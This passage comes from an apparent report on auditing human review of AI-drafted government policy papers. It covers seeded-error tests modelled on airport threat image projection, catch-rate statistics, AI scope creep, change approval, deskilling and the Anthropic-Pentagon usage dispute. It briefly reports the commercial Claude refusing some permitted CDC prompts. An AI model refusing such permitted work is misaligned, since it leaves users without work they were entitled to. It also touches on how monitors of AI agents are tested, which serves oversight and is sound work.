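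The returned papers are still worth reading, because there is little other written evidence that reviewers have authority. The auditor can find out whether each paper came back corrected or went up unchanged after a call from someone senior. He can also check whether governance committees have ever changed a decision, since Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that these committees may meet regularly without any recorded case of doing so.

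A log of the sources that the reviewer opened is more specific, since it shows whether she opened the evidence for a particular claim. The auditor can compare it with the list of claims that support the recommendation and see whether anyone opened the source of the main cost estimate. But a reviewer who opened eleven reports in a minute didn't read them, and a specialist who already knows the regulator's report well may not have needed to open it.

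An owner can write the use record after the event or copy it from the previous paper. To detect this, the auditor can look for identical wording across papers, check when the software created the record, and compare a few entries with the stored conversation. Even an honest record has limits because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues observe, a log "records production without establishing correctness". They also observe that people easily mistake documentation, which takes less effort than other safeguards, for accountability.

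In an interview, the auditor can ask the reviewer which claim she doubted most, what would have made her return the paper, and why it leaves out the option of steering wind farms to other regions. Someone who did the work can usually give specific answers. But an articulate official can make up a convincing account afterwards, and one who had only 20 minutes for the review may not admit it because she doesn't want to blame her manager.

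Asking a reviewer how confident she felt is nearly useless. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it. Policy work differs from programming, but there is no obvious reason why confidence would be a better guide to the quality of a policy submission, which nobody can run to see whether it works.

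Independent re-review gives stronger evidence but takes much more time. A second specialist reviews the same draft without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer found eight errors and the specialist finds six, including four of those eight. The specialist has found half of the first reviewer's errors, so her six are probably about half of all the errors, which makes 12 in total. Together they have found ten, so about two remain. The estimate assumes that the two people miss errors independently. Colleagues who trained in the same department probably miss some of the same errors, so the number remaining is likely to be higher.

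### Seeded errors and their origin in airport security

A seeded error is a mistake that a tester deliberately places in a draft to see whether reviewers catch it. The tester knows where every seeded error is, so he can count how many the reviewers miss.

The best-documented use of this idea is at airports. After a 1990 Act required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the human side of aviation security, the agency developed threat image projection. The software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb or weapon to the image of a passenger's real bag, or shows the screener an image of a fictitious bag that contains one.

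Fobes and McAnulty (1995), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System*, explain why people who screen bags for bombs should be shown fictional threats. Real bombs are so rare that a screener stops expecting them, and then needs stronger evidence before she raises the alarm. As she misses more threats, they seem even rarer. Frequent fictional threats, with immediate feedback, should keep her expecting real ones. The method also has to make her better at telling threats from harmless objects, because otherwise she would just stop more bags. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 50 good AI drafts is in a similar position to the screener.

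In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the FAA was bringing the system to checkpoint scanners, where it would also record screeners' responses. Many countries now require the system. At many airports that follow EU rules, screeners who catch too few of the fictional threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) found that machine operators at two airports had learned passwords meant for supervisors and used them to switch off the fictional bags that tested them, or to change their timing. In one case, operators changed the setting from one fictional bag in every 50, with a large random variation, to one in every three with no variation, so that they could predict each test.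 The auditors reported the problem but later found that the password was still the same and that someone had disabled the tests on one machine. They advised the FAA not to rely on the data until proper controls had been working for long enough. A department should apply the same rule to its own tests, and keep the schedule, the list of errors and the results away from the team under test.

The other difficulty is that the images can be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images from a European airport. Screeners there caught 88 per cent of the fictional threats, but the raters judged 34 per cent of the images unrealistic. A typical example was a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Such threats should be easier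 to spot, so the screeners would probably catch fewer than 88 per cent of real ones. Detection rates for fictional threats are still useful for comparing screeners, because those with higher rates also did better in a certification test.

The raters found fault with 65 per cent of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but with only 8 per cent of those that showed it inside a bag. In a policy paper, an invented claim that wind farms wait 900 years for a connection would be like the gun on the purse. A cost from the wrong year, in a table with five correct costs, is much closer to the errors that language models make.

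### Tests on people who review AI output

No published test appears to have measured how many seeded errors officials catch in AI-drafted policy papers. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap at AI companies. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested the software that monitors AI agents by seeding failures into records of the agents' work, but they know of no comparable published test of the people who act on the software's warnings. They propose measuring how often staff override deliberately flawed AI proposals on major decisions, which is close to what a department needs to know about submissions. As precedents, they cite the airport tests and the rules requiring American clinical laboratories to process samples whose results only the regulator knows.

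The evidence from other fields is thin. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of using AI responsibly in such investigations. The only directly relevant evidence it found came from a small study (n = 10), in which experts accepted fake reports on cyber threats as often as real ones. The trial with Pakistani doctors planted errors in AI advice, but it scored the doctors' diagnoses and did not count the errors they noticed.

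*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71, the worst 30, and all the systems together 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where the researcher had deleted information from a paper. People may have the same weakness, so a test for policy reviewers should include missing options and missing caveats as well as false figures, and report the results for each type separately. Otherwise a good score on false figures could hide the fact that nobody noticed the missing regional option.

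Specialists should check each seeded error before anyone uses it. *Tampered ML* (2026), another test of AI systems, has a procedure that a department could copy. A checker sees the original text and the altered version side by side, without knowing which is which, and chooses the sounder one. The tester then reveals the flaw, and the checker judges it valid, ambiguous or invalid. In the grid case, the tester would keep only the flaws that specialists called valid, because a reviewer shouldn't be marked down for not reporting something that specialists don't consider wrong.

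The test also needs some drafts without seeded errors, because a reviewer who sends back every draft would be counted as catching every error. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so readers can't tell from his figures whether the system that caught 71 errors also raised many mistaken objections.

Reviewers' catch rate may differ from one tool to the next. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people's ability to spot a face recognition system's false matches depended on the algorithm and its security settings. If the same is true of text, a department should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because reviewers who have learned one model's typical mistakes may miss another's.

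### What the numbers can support

Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, a rate of 70 per cent. With so few errors, luck has a large effect on the result. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a small sample, gives a 95 per cent interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.7), n is the number of seeded errors (20) and z is 1.96, the value for 95 per cent. The result is 0.67 plus or minus 0.19, or about 48 to 85 per cent. If the tester repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated in this way would contain the true rate. A larger test narrows the interval slowly:

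| Seeded errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 80 | 56 | 70% | 59% to 79% |
| 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

A second team that caught 17 of 20 would have an interval of 64 to 95 per cent. That interval overlaps so much with the first team's that the department couldn't tell which team was better. Putting several errors in one paper saves time but makes the result less certain than the table suggests, because a reviewer who finds one error may then look harder for others.

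If reviewers return 20 of every 1,000 papers and catch 70 per cent of the flawed ones, about 29 papers were flawed and about nine of those reached the minister. Across the interval for the catch rate, the number that reached the minister ranges from four to 22. This calculation optimistically assumes that the seeded errors are no easier to find than real ones.

The seeded errors will also be more common than real ones. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries that found hallucinations in 1.47 per cent of cases and omissions in 3.45 per cent. Errors this rare can escape a reader who checks one item at a time. A tester who planted errors in only 1.5 per cent of policy papers would need more than 1,300 papers to get 20 errors. Testers therefore have to plant them more often, and reviewers who meet errors more often tend to be more alert. Pistillo and colleagues add that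 people behave differently when they suspect a test. For both reasons, the measured catch rate is best treated as an upper estimate.

A sample of ordinary files needs similar caution. Suppose the auditor picks 30 of the department's submissions at random and finds evidence of proper review in all of them. If 10 per cent of all submissions lacked such evidence, the chance of picking none of them would be 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. He can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true share is no higher than about 10 per cent. He can't rule out a share of 5 per cent, because a clean sample would then still occur about one time in five.

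Dividing three by the number of clean files gives an approximate upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, on the share of all files that lack proper review. Thirty clean files give a limit of 10 per cent, and 100 give 3 per cent. If one of the 30 lacks proper review, the limit rises to about 15 per cent. These limits don't hold if the team chooses the files, or if the auditor replaces a missing file with one that is easier to find.

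### Keeping seeded errors away from ministers

The most realistic test would put a false figure in a live submission and wait to see whether the reviewer removes it. It would also be reckless. The wrong version could reach the minister, as it reached the court in the JMOR case. The reviewer might also quote the figure to a colleague before anyone tells her that it is false. Seeded errors should therefore go only into copies:

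1. The tester, who works outside the policy team, copies a draft into a separate workspace that has no route to the private office. A recent paper from another team is a good choice, because the reviewer hasn't seen it and the minister has already decided.
2. He plants the errors and keeps a list of each altered passage with its correct wording.
3. The software stores the copy's fingerprint on a blocked list. The approval button works normally on the reviewer's screen, but the submission system will never accept the file.
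4. The reviewer works on the copy with the usual time limit and the usual access to sources.
5. As soon as she decides, the software tells her that this was a test and shows her every error, including those she missed. The tester then deletes the copy.
6. The tester searches the team's live papers for the false statements and closes the test only when he finds none.

The fingerprint alone isn't enough, because someone could copy a false sentence into another document. The last step is meant to catch this, although it might miss a reworded sentence. The safest errors to plant are ones that would do little harm if they escaped, such as a wrong year for a regulator's report, but they are poor tests of whether reviewers catch mistakes that could change a decision. A department can plant more serious errors in papers about decisions that ministers have already taken, since nobody has a reason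 to reuse the text.

Reviewers should know that tests take place but not when. Each test paper takes as much of a reviewer's time as a real one. At the 45 minutes per review budgeted earlier, 20 test papers would take 15 hours, which is modest for a department but large for a team of nine. Several teams can share the work and pool their results.

### Objections to monitoring officials

Officials may object that logs meant for auditing papers will be used to monitor staff. The risk is real, because a record of who opened which document, and for how long, also shows how staff spend their day. A department can reduce this risk by favouring evidence about papers over evidence about people. *Looks Fine to Me* tracked its participants' gaze and physiological signals. Volunteers may accept that in an experiment, but officials should not have to accept it at work, and auditors don't need the data.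 Seeded errors and re-review are better evidence of whether review works than timings and clicks, and they are less intrusive.

The department can also let auditors open the logs only for sampled papers, show managers only team totals, and keep test results out of individual appraisals. Staff may not trust these limits until something goes wrong, a senior person demands a name, and the department refuses to give it. An exception for deliberate falsification is reasonable if the department writes it down beforehand.

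Another objection is that reviewers will work to look good on whatever is measured. If managers expect 20 minutes on each paper, reviewers will leave papers open for 20 minutes, and if managers expect a certain rejection rate, they will return sound papers. This is a good reason not to set targets for either. Trying to score well on seeded errors does less damage, since a reviewer who checks every source in case one is false is doing her job. But she may learn what seeded errors look like and search only for those. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry similarly that screeners will look for flaws in the projected image and stop looking for weapons. Changing the types of error and the people who write them helps, and occasionally re-reviewing real papers would show whether better test scores have led to better papers.

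The hardest objection is that officials need some privacy to tell a minister candidly that her favourite idea will fail. An official who expects to see her prompts in a newspaper may not ask the model for the strongest case against the minister's policy, even though a proper test of framing requires that question. She may also move the conversation to her own phone, where nobody can audit it.

This objection justifies strict limits on who reads the prompts and how long the department keeps them, but not a refusal to keep any, because without them even the reviewer can't tell how the question shaped the answer. Evidence about the review is also less sensitive than the advice. A department could publish how many papers it sampled, how many lacked proper review and what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers caught, without revealing what officials told ministers.

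### Checks from outside the department

An internal auditor still works for the organisation under audit. Outsiders are more independent, but each can see only part of what happened. The British arrangements are typical of the main types:

| Outside check | What it can reveal | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Audit office | Internal files, contracts, spending and test results | Whether the policy's aims were wise, which is outside its remit |
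| Parliamentary committee | Answers from ministers and officials in public, and papers it obtains | Officials' advice to ministers, which by convention they don't disclose |
| Published register | Which tools a department uses, for what, and with what safeguards | How an official used a tool on a particular paper |
| Information request | Actual prompts and answers, if the department holds them | Deleted records, most private use and exempt policy advice |

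An audit office has the best access to evidence of real review, but it examines few individual papers. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests questions for the audit and risk committees inside British public bodies. One is whether the organisation is identifying and reducing the risk of relying too much on automation. The guide lists human oversight among the possible safeguards, but none of its questions is about evidence that reviewers catch errors. A committee could ask for that evidence and the sample size behind it.

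Parliamentary committees are most useful once there is an incident to investigate, such as the Medicare breach in Australia. They are less likely to find an omission in a confidential submission that nobody has complained about. A committee can still ask a department's most senior official how many papers reviewers returned last year and what happened to those papers. The official can answer without disclosing the advice.

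Published transparency records, such as those for Redbox, describe the tool and the requirement that a human check its output, but they don't show whether anyone did. They can also be late, as the business and trade department's Redbox record was. Adding the latest catch rate to each record would take little work and give outsiders a figure to question.

*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign group Open Rights Group, proposes periodic audits of systems in use, compulsory incident reports, and an oversight authority that is independent of government and industry and answers to Parliament. The paper focuses on human rights, so a regulator on this model might concentrate on benefit or asylum decisions and rarely look at policy drafting. Incident reports would still help auditors check submissions to ministers, because a false claim found after a minister's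 decision is direct evidence that the review failed.

Freedom of information requests can uncover the prompts that officials give AI systems. In March 2025, New Scientist published ChatGPT prompts it had obtained this way from Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on. Readers could see his questions and ChatGPT's answers, but not whether the answers affected a decision or whether an official had checked them. A similar request by AlgorithmWatch to Germany's digital ministry produced no prompts.

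British departments can also refuse a request that would take too much staff time, or withhold material on policy-making when the public interest favours secrecy. How long the department keeps its records matters as much as these exemptions. Under the 30-day limit in the science and technology department's Redbox, prompts requested two months after a submission would be gone unless the owner had saved them with the use record.

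## Detecting scope creep and approving changes

Scope creep is growth in what a system does, reaches or influences that nobody with authority approved. Reviewers could catch every error in every grid submission and still not notice the assistant's role growing, because each reviewer sees one paper at a time and the growth shows only across many. People seldom conceal it. An official finds that the assistant is good at something new, a colleague copies her, and six months later the whole team works that way.

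Creep is any growth in a system's scope, large or small, that the right person hasn't approved. Even adding one collection of documents without permission counts. If the right person agrees to give a whole department a new drafting tool, that isn't creep, although it may still be a bad idea.

### Five ways a role grows

| What grows | How it might happen in the grid team | Sign | Control that catches it |
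|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | An official who uses the assistant to group consultation responses starts asking which arguments are strongest | Requests of a kind missing from the permitted list | Regular reading of a random sample of prompts |
| Data | An administrator adds a fourth collection so that one urgent search will work | Answers cite documents from outside the three named collections | A nightly comparison of the live index with the scope statement |
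| Tools | The supplier adds web search to the product, already switched on | Tool calls of a kind missing from earlier logs | Software that refuses every tool not on the list |
| Users | A neighbouring team borrows a login in a busy week | Activity from people other than the 11 named users | Personal logins, and access that lapses unless the owner renews it |
| Reliance | The software stays the same, but owners stop listing options before they open the assistant | Missing first lists; drafts that go up almost unchanged | Comparison of papers over time, including some written without AI |

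Adding data, tools or users makes the system's settings differ from its scope statement, and ordinary software can find that difference overnight. Using the system for a new task does not change its accounts, tools or collections, so the same check would miss it. For example, an official might write a long prompt that produces a complete submission, including a recommendation, and email the prompt to her colleagues.

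*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in hospitals, where staff may find their own uses for a language model and never report them. The paper suggests offering recognition and resources to people who register such uses. A policy department could do the same, and should promise not to punish anyone who reports one, because it can't assess a use it doesn't know about.

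Growing reliance on a system is the hardest kind of scope creep to detect. Kellogg and colleagues propose tracking how often users edit a model's output, accept it or escalate a problem, but a fall in edits may only mean that the drafts have improved.

Shuffling the options is a cleaner test. Suppose the assistant usually lists three options, and the first becomes the department's recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Officials may be choosing it because it comes first, or the model may be putting the strongest option first. To find out, the department could have software shuffle the options before the official sees them. If officials are choosing on merit, the option in each position should then be chosen about a third of the time. If the top option is still chosen 70 per cent of the time, officials are choosing by position. The test needs a few dozen papers, so a small team would have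 to pool its results with others.

### A monitoring example

The grid team's scope statement bars the assistant from writing recommendations. Suppose that in the first month users asked it to recommend a decision in 2 per cent of prompts. A year later, an auditor draws 200 prompts at random. If that rate hasn't changed, he should find about four such requests (200 × 0.02), but he finds 12.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of finding 12 or more if the true share is still 2 per cent:

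P(12 or more) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200 − k), summed over k from 0 to 11

Here k is the number of such requests in the sample, and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from 200. The result is about 0.0008, so chance alone would produce a sample like this slightly less than once in 1,000 times. The auditor has good reason to inquire but doesn't yet know that anyone has done anything wrong.

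The auditor should start by reading the 12 prompts. If one official wrote eight of them in an afternoon, the prompts aren't independent and the calculation doesn't apply. A new minister may have started asking for firmer recommendations. The person sorting the prompts may also have changed, and one person might count "what would you do about stalled projects?" as a request for a recommendation while another counts it as brainstorming. To check whether the sorting has changed, the auditor can mix some first-month prompts into the new batch and have the same person sort both. If the rise is real, he then checks whether any of the answers reached a submission.

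A department that waits for 12 before it acts will miss smaller changes:

| True share of such prompts | Chance that a sample of 200 holds 9 or more | Chance that it holds 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 2% | 0.08% |
| 4% | 41% | 11% |
| 6% | 85% | 54% |

If the alarm is set at 12 requests for a recommendation in a monthly sample, the auditor would miss a doubling of their share about nine times in ten. Setting it at nine catches more, but gives a 22 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It is better to add the samples together. Over six months the auditor would have read 1,200 prompts and would expect 24 requests for a recommendation. If the share had doubled, he would find about 48, a count that would almost never occur by chance.

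The launch figure also has to be reliable. If the 2 per cent came from only four requests among 200 prompts, the true share at launch could easily have been 1 per cent or 5. Even if the share never changed, 16 requests across two samples of 200 would split at least as unevenly as four and 12, with more in the later sample, about 4 per cent of the time. That is much weaker evidence of a change than a result with a one-in-1,000 chance. The department should therefore sort every prompt from the first month, or at least 1,000 of them, while the team is still using the assistant as the scope statement intended.

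### From Redbox to DBT Assist

The British business department's Redbox shows how a real system's role can change. It began as a general chat tool for summarising and searching documents. Dennen and Chernbumroong describe its successor, DBT Assist, as a set of task-specific tools. These include the Submissions Checker and InvestLens, which extracts information on companies from internal databases. In February 2026 the team was also working on a Negotiation Planner for trade precedents. DBT Assist still has a chat page, which, according to their caption, can draft, brainstorm, and search government sources and the web.

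The system became narrower in one respect. A tool for checking submissions is far easier to describe and test than an empty chat box. The Department for Business and Trade had also announced much of the expansion beforehand. Its Redbox record said the team wanted to connect internal data sources and create shared collections for small groups, and it left decisions about new users, models and features to senior leadership. Before the trial, the team went through the department's risk and technical design processes and got approval from its data protection and cyber security staff.

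So the department had a process for approving changes, but that doesn't show it used the process for each step, because a plan to connect internal data isn't permission to connect a particular database.

| Step | What would make it an approved expansion | What would make it creep |
|---|---|---|
| InvestLens reads internal databases | The databases' owners agreed, and someone extended the data protection assessment to cover them | The team relied on the approval for Redbox, whose users supplied their own documents |
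| Submissions Checker comments on advice before the minister sees it | A named official accepted this new influence after a test on old submissions | Officials began to treat a clean result as a substitute for the second reviewer |
| Negotiation Planner finds precedents | Someone decided whether this counts as the advanced planning that the Redbox record ruled out | The tool began to propose negotiating positions under a permission to find precedents |
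| Chat searches the web | Security staff assessed the new source of hostile text and the risk of leaks in search queries | The function arrived with an update and nobody turned it off |

Dennen and Chernbumroong were writing about design and don't describe the approvals. That omission is normal for a blog post and doesn't suggest that the approvals are missing. The two writers advise scoping tightly, measuring rigorously and building trust before expanding. A dated decision for each tool, the name of the person who made it, and the revised assessments would show whether the changes were approved.

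A new transparency record would help outsiders too. The government's guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, covers tools with a significant influence on decisions that have public impact. A program that criticises the argument in ministerial submissions could well have that influence, even though it never writes a recommendation.

The department has also changed and is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. If a reorganisation brings in new staff and files, a scope statement that permits "all departmental staff" to search "departmental records" can double in reach even if its wording stays the same. Naming the specific posts and collections in the statement avoids this.

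### A procedure for approving changes

Each step in the table would have been easy to judge against a written procedure. For the grid assistant it might run as follows:

1. **Fix the baseline.** The owner keeps the signed scope statement with a snapshot of the system on that date: the model version, standing instructions, tools, collections, accounts and first-month prompt counts.
2. **List the events that reopen approval.** These include any new task, collection, tool or group of users, a change of model or supplier terms, a serious error, and an unexplained rise in a monitored figure.
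3. **Name the approver.** This should be someone who answers for the consequences and doesn't run the product or need the new function for a deadline.
4. **Test again.** The team tests the new use, and repeats the old tests in case the change has damaged something that worked.
5. **Set an expiry date.** A new permission ends after three months unless the approver renews it after seeing the results.
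6. **Keep a way back.** The team keeps the previous version and settings, and a list of the papers that used the new function, so that it can recheck them if the function proves faulty.

A change request should fit on one page, and the approver should answer small requests within two days, because officials will find another way to get the work done if approval takes six weeks. In an emergency, a duty approver could allow a change for seven days, after which the software withdraws it automatically.

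When the department discovers scope creep, it can use the same form. The team suspends the new use, and the approver decides whether to formally approve it or remove it. Many of these uses will be worth keeping, but the approver should still ask for the tests.

Supplier updates need particular attention because, as Kellogg and colleagues point out, a user can't always tell when a supplier has changed a model. The contract should require notice of changes, let the department stay on a fixed version for a while, and provide a period in which the old and new versions both run. Suppliers eventually withdraw old models, so a fixed version only gives the department time to test.

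The grid team could keep 50 questions from past papers, with the options and facts that specialists think a good answer should contain. It would ask the old and new models each question five times and compare what they leave out. Running a few of these questions every week would also help catch an unannounced update. Kellogg and colleagues suggest tracking the time and computation each query takes, because a sudden shift can show that the model's behavior has changed.

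The paper also proposes grouping errors by ability instead of by task. In its invented example, a hospital uses one model for three kinds of summary. Each kind has too few cases of missing information to show a pattern, but together the cases show that the model drops information when the input exceeds a certain length. A department could pool errors from consultation summaries, briefings and meeting notes in the same way. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial, and it acknowledges that very risky uses will still need their own monitoring.

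The approver also needs to know how much work the existing use creates. techUK's *From AI pilot to operational use*, a guest article from the supplier Whitespace, describes software that searched thousands of Surrey County Council contracts for termination clauses. It advises teams, before extending the software's scope, to check what it missed, which findings needed correcting and how much effort reviewers spent. It argues that completing a batch of work doesn't automatically justify a wider rollout. The article promotes Whitespace's product and gives no error rates, but its advice to check first would slow the company's own sales.

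### Losing the skill to work without it

A department can restore old software in an afternoon, but it may take far longer to restore its staff's ability to do the work by hand. Kellogg and colleagues warn that when staff lose their skills, it becomes difficult to take a deteriorating model offline. The last step of the procedure would then be useless.

The loss also reinforces itself, because an official who writes fewer options papers becomes slower and less sure of her judgement, so she turns to the assistant sooner. She also becomes a weaker reviewer, because she knows less about what a good paper should contain. The logs would still show steady use by the same people for the same permitted tasks.

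Nobody seems to have measured this directly among policy officials. The most relevant evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without it afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from noticing a missing policy option.

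Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI. In the grid team, each official could write every tenth brief unaided. Under the invented budget earlier, each of these briefs would take two and a half hours longer than an AI-assisted one, including review, so the team would lose about a tenth of the total time saved. Specialists could also count how many of the serious options each unaided brief contains and see whether the number falls from year to year.

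Officials need to keep practising how to frame a problem, list the options and judge whether evidence supports a claim, because they use these skills both to check the assistant and to replace it. They don't need to practise formatting references. Junior officials are the harder case, because someone who has used an assistant since her first week did not build these skills first. The Institute for Government's worry about how juniors build expertise applies directly to them, and they should probably write far more than one brief in ten themselves.

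### Governments that widened AI's role openly

Some governments have decided to give AI a much larger role and have announced it. Their announcements mix decisions already made with hopes, so it helps to separate the two.

The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, which Skerry criticised, became public when the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported it in January 2026. The department had demonstrated the idea to its staff the month before. A presenter told them that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a regulation, and the department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. ProPublica also reported, citing an unnamed member of staff, that the department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

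Senior officials, including the department's general counsel, backed this plan, so it wasn't scope creep as defined here. But the department could have been more open about it. Staff learned of the plan in a presentation, and the public from a journalist. A published scope statement would have let people ask beforehand which parts of a rule Gemini could write and who would check them.

The United Arab Emirates itself announced that its cabinet had approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025. The office would use AI to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services and to suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. In June 2025 the prime minister announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

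The cabinet had approved the office, but the 70 per cent was a forecast, and neither announcement named a law that AI had drafted. The word "advisory" also leaves most of the important questions open. A system that comments on every proposal while ministers debate it would have far more influence than one that sends them a background note before each meeting. Anyone judging the change would need to know what information the system receives, when it gives advice and who can leave that advice out of the papers.

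Approving changes openly lets critics challenge the decision and hold a person responsible for it. It doesn't replace testing, because a minister can authorise a system to draft laws before anybody has measured how often its drafts are wrong.

### Suppliers' use limits

A department's leaders may approve an expansion that the supplier refuses to allow. Most suppliers have a usage policy that rules out certain uses, and customers accept it by contract. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the US Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) tested how far such a policy can restrain a government.

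American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, a form of advisory work, among the uses. By January 2026, according to the order, the usage policy for the department allowed far more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person directing them.

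In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform. The department wanted to replace the restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. It said it was drawing on its knowledge of how its models fail, without second-guessing military operations, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

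The department held that the government makes military decisions and that no supplier should have a veto over them. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. The department later told the court that it couldn't trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier over dangers such as sabotage. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the courts reached different results.

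On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no reasonable basis to think the company would sabotage its model. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds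 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the appeals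 ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

The usage policy was a weaker limit on scope than the size of the dispute suggests. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on the department were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software or directly see how the department used its model. The appeals court's majority emphasised that Anthropic also trains restrictions into Claude. Such restrictions can take effect without anyone monitoring use. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. But the agency hadn't chosen those refusals and apparently hadn't planned for them.

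Relying on a company for this is also open to the fair objection that voters can remove a government but have no similar power over a supplier. The usual answer is that a company may decline to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the customer may buy elsewhere. But because the customer can buy elsewhere, a supplier's policy can give the public only limited protection.

The limits in this dispute would make no difference to ordinary policy advice. Neither would stop the grid team from letting Claude write its recommendations. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. If a civilian department bought a system on those terms, only the law and the department's own rules would restrict it, and the laws on AI mostly do not restrict general policy advice. The department should copy any supplier limit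 it wants to keep into its scope statement, and reopen approval if a limit is removed from the contract.
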